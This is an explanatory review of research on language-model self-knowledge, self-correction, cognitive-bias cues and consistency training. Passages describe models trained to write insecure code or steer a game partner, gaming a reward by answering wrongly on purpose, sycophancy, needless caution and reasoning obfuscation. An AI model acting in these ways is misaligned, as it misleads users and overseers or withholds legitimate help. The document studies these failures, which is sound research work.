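Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, investigated how little training a model needs to be able to describe its own trained behaviour. They trained Gemma-2-9B to take risks, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code, and Gemma-2-27B to steer the other player in a word game into saying a target word. The training changed only a very small set of added weights in a single layer. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The trained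 behaviour was described in 100% of replies for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two target words in the game. Training a much larger set of added weights across all layers gave 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%, in the same order.

Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced most of the effect by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. When they used the vector from the risk experiment on questions about code, or the reverse, only 10 to 22% of replies described the behaviour in question. They conclude that the models may be adopting a different persona in each context instead of developing general self-awareness.

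The risk result also has a simpler possible explanation. A model that has learned to prefer risk may answer "risk" to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" because the question triggers the same preference, without any inspection of its past choices. Researchers had also deliberately trained all of these behaviours as consistent habits. A heuristic such as "short distance, so walk" usually gives the right answer, so a model may be much less likely to describe it as a fault.

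Evidence is mixed on how well models can predict their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that leading models predict their own success at better than chance, but that this is especially hard on difficult or unfamiliar tasks. It also describes a study in which GPT-5, unlike the older GPT-4o, was about as good as people at explaining how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision. Results from small or old models may therefore understate how well the strongest models can report on themselves.

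### Training models to know what they know

A model needs more than a general description of itself to detect an error in a particular answer, because it has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* by asking a model trivia questions directly and asking it, in a separate conversation, whether it knew each answer.

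Counting how often the two replies match has the same flaw as a test made only of trap questions. A model that gets 90% of the questions right can score 90% by always claiming to know. Park and colleagues therefore compare two rates: how often the model says yes when its direct answer is right (the hit rate), and how often it says yes when its direct answer is wrong (the false-alarm rate). Their measure is

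d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A d′ of 0 means that the claims carry no information about which answers are right, and values around 1 indicate moderate sensitivity. The two rates in the table follow from the accuracy and failure figures that Park and colleagues publish.

| Model | Says yes when right | Says yes when wrong | d′ |
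|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| Gemma3 4B, before training | 20% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Gemma3 4B, after training | 69% | 34% | 0.92 |

The training makes many copies of a model with slightly different random changes to the weights, scores each copy on both kinds of question, and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored well. A copy earns one point for a right answer and another for correctly stating whether it knows the answer. Without the point for right answers, a model could earn full marks by answering every question wrongly on purpose and saying it does not know the answer.

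The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training. When Park and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5 3B to reply "I don't know", it chose appropriately between answering and abstaining in 78% of cases, up from 60%. They also taught the 1.5-billion-parameter version a set of invented facts, so that familiar wording could not help it guess what it knew. Training on ordinary trivia then raised its d′ on the invented facts from 0.20 to 0.65.

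This is good evidence that training can improve how well a model judges what it has memorised, but it doesn't show that the model would notice a heuristic error. In the comparison study, models often had the relevant numbers and still chose the wrong item. A model in that position might report, with apparent justification, that it knows the answer.

### Finding the wrong step

A model can also judge that an answer is wrong without being able to find the mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, science and common sense. In the main experiment, they checked each answer against the correct one and told the model when it was wrong. The model then had to name the first faulty step, go back to the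 step before it, and continue from there.

Models went back far enough to remove the first mistake in 60 to 80% of cases when they produced one complete step at a time, but in only 30 to 45% when they wrote their reasoning as continuous text. Restarting was two to four times as likely to lead to the right answer if no mistake remained in the earlier steps. The method gained 20 to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, though part of this gain came from writing separate steps, before any correction.

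Three other language models, rather than people, marked the true location of the mistakes, and all three agreed on the step in only 51% of cases. Samanta and colleagues also concede that the gains may come from structured retrying instead of genuine correction. Retrying is less likely to help with heuristic errors, which tend to recur across attempts.

The outside check was essential because, when the models judged their own answers, a single self-check flagged 68% of the wrong answers but also a third of the right ones.

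### Asking a model to check its answer

Whether it helps to have a model check its own answer depends on how many right answers the check changes to wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer, review the answer, and answer again. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues tested it with and without the correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

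| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | Stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

If revision stops once an answer is correct, no right answers are lost, so accuracy cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, even guessing among the remaining options would raise it. Without this protection, accuracy fell in all four cases. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy also fell slightly, and Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on arithmetic. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra prompt asking for a review can push the model away from a good first answer, which would make the request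 itself a kind of cue.

Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from unfair comparisons. When several copies of a model debated the answer, giving nine responses in total, they scored 83.0% on arithmetic, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In a writing task, the request for review contained fuller instructions than the original prompt. When they put those instructions into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and the review lowered the score to 75.1%.

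That finding came from 2023 models and no longer holds as a general rule. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and found that a range of open models often corrected them while continuing the same answer. Correcting a planted mistake differs from finding one's own, but the result suggests that models can act on a conflict in their text.

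Unaided review of a finished answer was still risky in the 2026 tests by Samanta and colleagues. One self-check per round broke 10.9% of the answers that had been right and fixed 6.2% of those that had been wrong. If a is the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that the check breaks, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

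For a model that starts at 80% accuracy, the check adds 1.2 points by fixing wrong answers and removes 8.7 by breaking right ones. It would raise accuracy only for a model that started below f / (f + b), or about 36%, where f is the share of wrong answers fixed and b is the share of right answers broken. A stricter rule, which reopened an answer only when all nine checks marked it wrong, broke 6.0% of right answers and fixed 3.5% of wrong ones, so the break-even point hardly changed.

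Samanta and colleagues improved the procedure by returning to the model's first answer whenever the model called its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, or ran out of attempts. Correction did the most damage in these cases. With this safeguard, the procedure fixed more answers than it broke in nearly every round and did better than two older self-revision methods on every model except the smallest.

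### Planning, monitoring and evaluation

*Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) reports a threefold rise in successful self-corrections from a prompt based on a psychological theory of how people regulate their thinking. The prompt instructs the model to plan its approach, monitor each step and evaluate the result. Volunteers compared 580 pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. Where an answer contained a mistake, they recorded whether the model acknowledged doubt, identified the mistake, tried to fix it and improved the answer.

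| | Plan, monitor, evaluate | All other prompts | Step by step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a mistake | 24 | 43 | 12 |
| Acknowledged doubt | 15 (63%) | 22 (51%) | 7 (58%) |
| Identified the mistake | 14 (58%) | 12 (28%) | 4 (33%) |
| Tried to fix it | 13 (54%) | 20 (47%) | 7 (58%) |
| Improved the answer | 12 (50%) | 7 (16%) | 3 (25%) |

The threefold rise is from 7 of 43 mistakes leading to an improvement to 12 of 24. The comparison group includes prompts that asked for a direct answer without reasoning, where only 1 mistake in 20 led to an improvement. Compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, the rate doubled, from 3 of 12 to 12 of 24, and a difference between groups this small could easily be due to chance. The mistakes were also on different questions, so some may have been easier to fix than others.

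The table shows more clearly where correction fails. With the other prompts, the model acknowledged doubt in about half of its faulty answers but identified the mistake in just over a quarter. It attempted 20 fixes, although it had identified only 12 mistakes, and 13 of the fixes failed. The model often expressed doubt under every prompt, so a reply containing "I may be wrong" is weak evidence that it has found a mistake.

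Accuracy on full test sets did not rise in proportion. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B scored 91.7% with both the new prompt and a direct question, while Llama-3-8B fell from 80.7% to 69.6% with the new prompt. On CorrectBench, which tests whether models can find and correct logical inconsistencies, the new prompt raised Llama-3-8B's score from 52.9% to 68.1%, but asking it to think step by step gave 75.0%. Elenjical and colleagues suspect that the prompt's three phases overload a small model that has no training in long reasoning, and that following the format distracts it from the problem.

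## Telling a model about its errors in the prompt

Elenjical and colleagues tested a planning and monitoring prompt that has a model look for mistakes but doesn't list the likely ones. A prompt can also describe the error. Suppose a user writes, "Most people I asked say the Danube is longer than the Nile. Which is longer?" The first sentence is a cue, and the table lists five ways to stop a model from following it, starting with the one that gives the least help.

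| Method | Example | How it could work |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "Watch out for cognitive biases." | The model checks the question for anything suspicious. |
| Named bias | "Don't adopt a view just because most people hold it." | The model knows what kind of cue to look for. |
| Exact feature | "Ignore the sentence about what most people say." | The model only has to disregard that sentence. |
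| Procedure | "Write down both lengths, then compare them." | The model produces the relevant facts before it answers, whether or not it notices the cue. |
| Rewritten question | "Which is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" | The model never reads the cue. |

More specific warnings leave less for the model to detect, but whoever writes them has to know more about the error beforehand. A developer can put a general warning in front of every question, but has to know which sentence is misleading to write an exact one. Rewriting the question works only if there is something to delete, so it doesn't work for many everyday traps. In the car-wash question, for example, the short distance is an ordinary part of the problem, and a model could not answer the gift card version without it.

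### General warnings

The shortest prompt of this kind is "Could you be wrong?", which doesn't mention bias. Psychologists use this question to improve human decisions, and Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, put it to ChatGPT-4o after the model had answered. In one case the model had to assign the name Sara or John to each word in a list, and it gave Sara the words about family and John the words about business. When asked the question, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. In another case it had answered a question about an invented disease, although "I don't know" was one of the options. After the follow-up, it said that the disease appeared to be fictional.

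Hills ran each of his three cases more than ten times, with consistent results. The results show that the model could produce relevant criticism when asked. But the first answer had a fault in all three cases, so they don't show what the follow-up does to a good answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests of unaided self-correction, asking models to review their answers made them abandon many right ones. "Yes, I could be wrong" is true of almost any answer, so the reply is useful only if specific reasons follow.

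*Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of warnings. It introduced BiasBuster, a set of 13,465 prompts, most of which cast the model as an admissions officer judging invented students. To test framing, the effect of how a question is worded, some prompts asked whether the model would admit a student and others asked whether it would reject the same student. GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of students when asked about admitting them and 78.0% when asked about rejecting them.

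Adding one sentence that told the model to be mindful of cognitive bias widened GPT-4's gap to 47.0 points but narrowed GPT-3.5's from 16.5 to 3.5 points. Both models are now old, but general warnings typically produce mixed results like these.

Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) ran a newer and broader test in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*. They gave models software development dilemmas in two versions, one neutral and one with an added cue, such as a remark that one of the two options had worked well before. A program in the logic language Prolog derived the same decision for both versions, so a model that reasons correctly should not change its answer. They counted how often the models' answers changed, for eight kinds of bias and six inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

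| Added instruction | Answers changed by the cue |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| General warning | 10.3% |
| "You are an unbiased engineer" | 10.2% |
| General warning and unbiased engineer | 8.3% |
| State best practices, then decide | 7.2% |
| State best practices, then decide, with general warning | 6.3% |

The general warning lowered the rate by 2.6 points. Combining it with the unbiased persona lowered the rate by 4.6 points, a reduction that was statistically significant across all biases and models together but not for any single bias. So a general warning probably helps a little on these dilemmas, but developers cannot rely on it to reduce any particular bias.

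A low rate of changed answers shows that the cue had little influence, but it doesn't show that the model judged the dilemmas well. The right answer is the same in both versions of a dilemma, so a model that always chose Option A would get a perfect score on this measure, which it could not do in a paired test.

### Warnings that name the bias

A prompt can also warn the model about a specific bias. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (AAMAS, May 2026), Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues had one model write such warnings for others. They added one of three cues to each of 937 yes/no questions: the user's own guess, a claim from a recent news article, or a statement that everyone else had given a certain answer. QwQ, a reasoning model, classified the bias in each prompt and wrote a warning that explained it. The warning came straight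 after the cue.

All five models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, became more accurate with the warnings. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better than on the original questions, which had no cue. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues take this as a sign that the warnings made the models reason more carefully.

The warning may instead have simply made models more likely to reject the suggested answer. That answer was always wrong, so a model could score 100% on yes/no questions by choosing the opposite. Rejecting the suggestion more often would therefore raise accuracy above the original level even if the models reasoned no better about the question. To separate the two explanations, the test would need cues that are sometimes right. A model that had learned to weigh the cue would still benefit from the correct ones, while a model that merely rejected it would get those questions wrong.

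The results also suggest that a warning's usefulness depends on how well the model writing it detects the bias. On a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, QwQ scored 1.00 for the appeal to everyone else and 0.91 for the news article. It scored 0.12 for the user's guess, because it usually classified the prompt as unbiased. The warnings also reduced the effect of this cue the least. The user's guess may simply be a stronger cue, since it did the most damage without warnings too, but a warning written by a model that has overlooked the bias is unlikely to help much.

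A prompt can also show the model an example of the bias instead of only naming it. Echterhoff and colleagues tried this with the admissions questions, often with poor results. When they showed GPT-4 one example of inconsistent decisions and one of consistent decisions, its framing gap grew from 40.5 to 57.0 points. The smaller of two Llama 2 models had admitted almost nobody under either wording, but after a single example it admitted 99.6% of students under one wording and 100% under the other. The example had switched the model's default answer from rejecting to admitting. Measuring only the gap would have missed this change, because the gap was tiny both before and after.

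### Naming the misleading feature

In two studies of models that read images as well as text, most of the problem remained even when the prompt pointed to the exact feature behind the errors. This suggests that the model's failure to find the problem isn't the only reason vague warnings fail.

Image-reading models use the surroundings of an object as a shortcut for recognising it. For example, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.2 recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes but in only 83% of pictures with unusual surroundings, such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. Their program, SpurLens, searches for such misleading features automatically by comparing a model's answers on pictures with and without each candidate feature.

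Hosseini and colleagues then tried to remove the effect with prompts, on three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. One prompt warned about misleading backgrounds in general. Another added a list of objects that often appear near the one in question. A third named only the feature that had misled the model most on these pictures, which a developer would not normally know. For pictures that contain the misleading feature, the first number in each cell of the table is how often the model recognised an object that was there, and the second is how often it reported an object that was not there.

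| Prompt | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 98.1% / 9.5% | 95.1% / 11.0% | 91.4% / 12.5% |
| General warning about backgrounds | 97.5% / 16.4% | 95.6% / 15.1% | 99.2% / 24.6% |
| Warning with a list of features | 96.5% / 5.5% | 73.3% / 4.8% | 94.8% / 11.1% |
| Warning about the strongest feature | 97.0% / 4.8% | 95.2% / 10.3% | 89.6% / 9.5% |

Naming the strongest feature in the warning halved Qwen2-VL's false reports, from 9.5% to 4.8%, but helped the other two models much less. All three still reported absent objects five to seven times as often when the feature was in the picture as when it wasn't. They also still missed more real objects when the usual surroundings were absent.

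One reason may be that the warning comes too late. In these models, a separate vision encoder turns the picture into numbers before the language model combines them with the text. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output alone and found that the classifier depended on the surroundings about as much as Qwen2-VL did. If the numbers already mix up the hydrant with the street, no wording of the question can fully separate them. This explanation doesn't apply directly to text cues, which have no separate encoder.

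The other study, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar limit in newer models. The researchers made 554 pairs of pictures in which the second picture has an unusual number of some part, such as a parrot with four legs, and asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to count the part. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the normal number in 39.1% of their answers about altered pictures, so they seem to have recalled that number instead of counting.

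Alzahrani and colleagues then told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy on the altered images rose 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People scored 97.5% without this instruction and 97.8% with it, so the instruction closed about a tenth of the gap between models and people.

The gain is small but looks real. The two pictures in a pair have different right answers, and the instruction had little effect on the normal pictures, so the models did not simply switch to unusual numbers. Other remedies did no better. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised accuracy by 3.8 points, and artificially increasing the 14 open models' attention to the relevant part of the picture raised it by 3.3. Since increasing attention gave the models no new information, the last result suggests that they already had some of the visual information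 they needed and underused it.

### Procedures

A procedure is meant to make the model write down whatever the right answer depends on and base its answer on that. The model doesn't have to notice the cue for this.

Telling models to reason step by step is the simplest procedure, but on the software dilemmas it raised the share of answers that changed with the cue from 12.9% to 16.1%. Without any added instruction, the model most affected by cues was a version of DeepSeek R1, which developers had trained to reason at length. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that the cue skews reasoning rather than preventing it. This fits Lehmann and colleagues' finding that models sometimes settle on an answer and then produce numbers to justify it. Yet in that same study, reasoning raised accuracy on comparisons such as the lengths of rivers. Perhaps reasoning helps when the model has to retrieve a fact but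 does harm when the prompt supplies an argument for the wrong option, though no experiment here tests that directly.

Sovrano and colleagues got better results by telling models to state the relevant rules of good practice first and base their decision on them. One such rule is to prefer the design that is easier to maintain when a system has to last. People take these rules for granted and leave them out of the question, but the researchers' Prolog program could not solve a dilemma without them. They suspected that a cue makes a model more likely to skip recalling the rules. The procedure lowered the rate of changed answers to 7.2%, and adding a general warning lowered it to 6.3%, about half the original rate. With the warning, the reduction was statistically significant for six of the eight biases. On the quarter of dilemmas that take the most steps to solve, the rate fell from 17.0% to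 12.2%, which could be due to chance.

The procedure failed for hindsight bias, where the cue reveals how a decision turned out. Having the models state best practices did not reduce the cue's effect and sometimes increased it. Sovrano and colleagues think the models chose practices to fit the outcome they had just read about. When the researchers instead supplied the practices from the Prolog program, hindsight bias fell more than with any other method. None of the six models was among the strongest available, and Sovrano and colleagues say the results may differ for stronger models.

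In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, one older model never recommended driving in 20 runs of the car-wash question without help. With the template that makes a model write down the situation and the task first, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs.

The template clearly changed this model's answer to this question, since the difference between 0 and 17 out of 20 is far too large to be chance. With only twenty runs, the true success rate with the template could be anywhere between about 62 and 97%. All the runs repeated a single question, so even a thousand of them would provide no evidence about the template's effect on other questions, such as those about petrol stations or heavy sofas.

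The results also don't show whether the model became more selective, because the study measured only how often it chose to drive when driving was right. Its selectivity would be 0.85 if it always walked the 50 metres for a gift card, but 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 if the template also made it drive there in 85% of runs. There is some reason to expect a figure closer to 0.85, because in all 17 successful runs the model had written that the task was to get the car to the car wash. A model that had only become more likely to drive would have no need to mention this. Still, 20 runs of the gift-card version would have taken little compute and answered the question for this pair.

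Procedural instructions rarely helped in the paired test by Li and colleagues, so the car-wash result may not extend far. But some of their models had almost no trap errors left to fix, whereas the older model in the car-wash study failed every time. A procedure may help a weak model a great deal on a question it always gets wrong but do little for a strong model whose remaining errors are mostly needless caution.

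### Rewriting the question

The largest gains came from removing the cue from the question before the model answered. Echterhoff and colleagues had each model rewrite a prompt so that it would not bias a reader, then answer its own version. With this method, GPT-4 admitted 27% of students under one wording of the admissions question and 28% under the other, reducing its framing gap from 40.5 points to 1 point. Only 2.7% of its rewritten prompts still contained the one-sided wording.

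The method makes two different questions nearly identical, so the model answers them the same way, but it doesn't improve the model's judgement. That is often enough for the user, but the model is still as easy to mislead if the rewrite misses something. Some biases also don't come from the question. Echterhoff and colleagues found that a model's earlier admission decisions in a conversation influenced its later ones, which they couldn't prevent by deleting a sentence. Instead, they showed the models all the students together and let them revise their decisions. The two Llama 2 models changed 40 to 52% of their decisions, which looks more like instability than correction.

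A single rewrite can also miss some cues when a prompt contains several. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, therefore propose a repeated process called self-adaptive cognitive debiasing. The model checks the prompt sentence by sentence, marks any sentence that could cause bias, identifies the kind of bias, and then rewrites the prompt. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to remove.

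They tested it on two-choice questions from finance, medicine and law. The cues were a claim that 70% of the questions have a certain answer, a claim that most people choose that answer, and a threat of punishment for wrongly choosing the other one. The table shows accuracy on the finance questions when all three cues pointed to the wrong answer at once.

| Model | No remedy | Warning | Single rewrite | Repeated search and rewrite |
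|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8% | 83.8% | 77.4% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 71.2% | 82.2% | 83.2% |

Averaged over prompts with one cue and prompts with several, GPT-4o scored 61.5% without a remedy, 72.0% with a warning, 92.5% with a single rewrite and 95.0% with the repeated procedure. A single rewrite therefore gave most of the improvement over a warning. The extra steps in the repeated procedure helped when there were several cues, especially for GPT-3.5. With only one cue, the two kinds of rewriting worked about equally well for GPT-4o, though Lyu and colleagues tested it on only 100 questions per condition. Showing GPT-4o examples of biased and unbiased answers again hurt performance, lowering its average to 24.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

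As in the AAMAS tests, there were only two answers and the cues always favoured the wrong one, so a model could get full marks by rejecting whatever the cues favoured. If rewriting removes the cue, the model can't do this and has to answer the question itself. The high scores after rewriting are therefore better evidence of a return to normal performance than equally high scores after a warning would be.

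Rewriting the prompt can delete good evidence as well as bad. If 70% of the questions really had the answer B, that would have been a good reason to lean towards B when in doubt. Deleting the threat of punishment changes the problem itself, because someone who wanted to avoid punishment would be sensible to choose the unpunished option. Deleting a user's suggestion also removes the help it gives when it is right.

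### How a warning can backfire

A warning could do harm by making a model distrust evidence that it should use, or by drawing its attention to the cue it is meant to ignore. The existing data better support the first possibility.

The clearest case of excessive distrust is Llama 3.2 in the tests by Hosseini and colleagues. With the list of misleading features in the prompt, it reported absent objects less often (4.8% instead of 11.0%), but it also recognised real ones less often (73.3% instead of 95.1%). Its recognition of real objects in unusual surroundings fell too, from 84.7% to 63.2%. This should have held steady or improved if the list had only made the model discount the surroundings, so the model had become less likely to report objects in general.

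Li and colleagues also found excessive distrust with text, where their instruction to imagine the most conspicuous resource missing made DeepSeek R1 needlessly cautious much more often. Such instructions don't always have this effect. In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, the instruction to count only what is visible hardly affected accuracy on normal pictures. But excessive distrust may be more common than the published results suggest, because Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues tested warnings about text cues using only wrong cues. Their studies in effect measured how often models followed harmful cues, but not whether the warnings also made models ignore helpful ones.

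The evidence for the elephant effect is weaker. The general warning about backgrounds raised false reports in all three image-reading models, and nearly doubled them in LLaVA, from 12.5 to 24.6%. But the same prompt also included instructions to describe every object in the picture and not to ignore real ones, which may have encouraged the model to say yes more often. LLaVA's recognition of real objects rose too, from 91.4 to 99.2%, as one would expect if it were saying yes more often. When Hosseini and colleagues added the list of misleading features to this prompt, false reports fell below their original level in every model. If mentioning a feature made models rely on it more, adding the list should have increased false reports.

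The wider framing gap in GPT-4 after a general warning doesn't support the elephant effect either, because the warning contained nothing about how the question was worded. On the software dilemmas, asking models to explain why their decision might be biased barely affected the rate of changed answers, which was 13.3% compared with 12.9%. The AAMAS warnings, which described the cue at length and came right after it, raised accuracy in all five models.

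## Training a model to answer the same with and without a cue

Echterhoff and colleagues got their largest improvement by having a model delete the cue from a question before answering it. Consistency training aims for the same result without this step, by fine-tuning the model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it does to the same prompt without it.

### One question, step by step

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) first ask the model a plain question, such as "What is −8 × −4?" with the options A (−4), B (4), C (32) and D (−32), and record its answer, say C. They then put a cue above the question, such as "I believe the best solution is B", and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to answer C to this version too. The target answer is the same whatever the cue says, so over many questions the model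 learns to rely less on such cues.

Developers don't need to know the correct answer, such as that −8 × −4 is 32, because the target is whatever the model answered without the cue. They can therefore train on questions whose answers are hard to check, and produce fresh targets for each new model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared fresh targets with answers from an older model, GPT-3.5. Training on GPT-3.5's answers gave worse results for all five models they trained, except that the smallest model resisted sycophancy equally well with either set of targets.

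The drawback is that the target, the model's answer to the plain question, can be wrong. If the model answers D but the correct answer is C, training makes it more likely to answer D even when the cue names C. In the data of Gupta and colleagues, the cue named the right answer on 239 of 1,213 questions. For the smaller of their two models, the target contradicted the cue on 144 of those 239, so training pushed the model to reject a correct suggestion. At best, the method restores the accuracy the model has without cues. It can also reinforce existing faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that already sycophantic models became more sycophantic.

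### Four things to match

The four published versions differ in what has to stay the same when the cue is added.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to produce the same output text with a cue as without it. The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on prompts that contain a cue, using the model's own answers and reasoning from the prompts without the cue as targets. Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced it in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024).

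Irpan and colleagues' activation consistency training (ACT) trains a model to match its activations on a prompt with a cue to those on the plain prompt. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each word at each layer. The researchers first tested the idea without training, by copying the activations from the plain prompt into the run with the cue, a technique called patching. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT matches activations only for the words after the cue, because training on all the words made the model's behaviour unstable.

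*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes attention consistency training (AttCT). When a model processes a word, components called attention heads draw information from earlier words, and each head divides its attention among them in shares that add up to 100%. AttCT penalises differences in these shares between prompts with and without the cue.

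Rate matching consistency training (RMCT) trains a model to choose the cued answer equally often with and without the cue. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to match only this rate, so the training doesn't constrain how the model words its answer or reasoning.

| Method | What it matches | Objective |
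|---|---|---|
| BCT | Output text | Minimise −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the uncued answer y given the prompt with the cue |
| ACT | Activations | Minimise the average of (h − h₀)², where h are the activations with the cue and h₀ the original model's without it |
| AttCT | Attention | Minimise the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between distributions, 0 if they are identical) between attention with and without the cue |
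| RMCT | Rate of choosing the cued answer | Reward each answer with −(p − p₀)(t − p), where p and p₀ are the rates with and without the cue, and t is 1 for the cued answer and 0 for any other |

Suppose a model chooses B in 40% of its answers with the cue and 5% without it. Under RMCT, each B answer gets a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21, and any other answer gets −(0.40 − 0.05) × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14. The model therefore shifts away from B until the two rates are equal and every reward is zero.

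### Trained and new cues in the original studies

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 examples with one type of cue, a suggested answer. They tested it on new questions with that cue and with eight types it hadn't been trained on. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model gave a particular wrong answer with the cue than without it. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control is GPT-3.5 trained on its own answers without any cues.

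| Cue | What the prompt contains | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | The user questions a correct first answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Planted earlier answer | A wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrong worked example | The same question shown earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
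| Distractor argument | Reasoning for a wrong option, which the user doesn't vouch for | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares | A square marks the right option in the examples and a wrong one in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight | Examples where the outcome of a bet happens to match its quality, then one where it doesn't | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Distractor fact | An irrelevant fact about one option, such as its first letter | 14 | 12 | 6 |
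| Option order | Two texts to compare, shown in either order | 51 | 48 | 49 |

BCT removed 86% of the trained cue's effect and, on average, 37% of the effect of the other eight cues, compared with 12% for the control. When the training data used one wording of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction for the held-out cues was only 20%. Chua and colleagues suggest that the effect of distractor arguments persisted because models copy the flawed steps, and that the effect of option order persisted because the prompt contains no text for the model to ignore.

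Each training cue pointed to a random option, so the model could not succeed by always rejecting the user's suggestion. But every cue in the tests pointed to a wrong answer, so the tests did not measure how the trained model responds to correct cues.

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with ACT on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and BCT did so without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. Gautam and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and found that AttCT removed about 98% of the effect of suggested answers on a "held-out" test, far more than BCT did. Gupta and colleagues checked the evaluation code and found that the test used new questions but reused the cue wordings from training, so the result doesn't show that AttCT works on new types of cue. Gautam and colleagues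 also note that none of the versions they tried worked well on an older set of sycophancy questions from Anthropic.

Imran and colleagues used BCT and RMCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to resist distractor arguments. BCT reduced the effect of these arguments more than RMCT did. On five types of cue held out from training, the two methods did equally well for Llama. For GPT-OSS-20B, only RMCT lowered the average effect of the held-out cues, because BCT made the model follow planted earlier answers more often.

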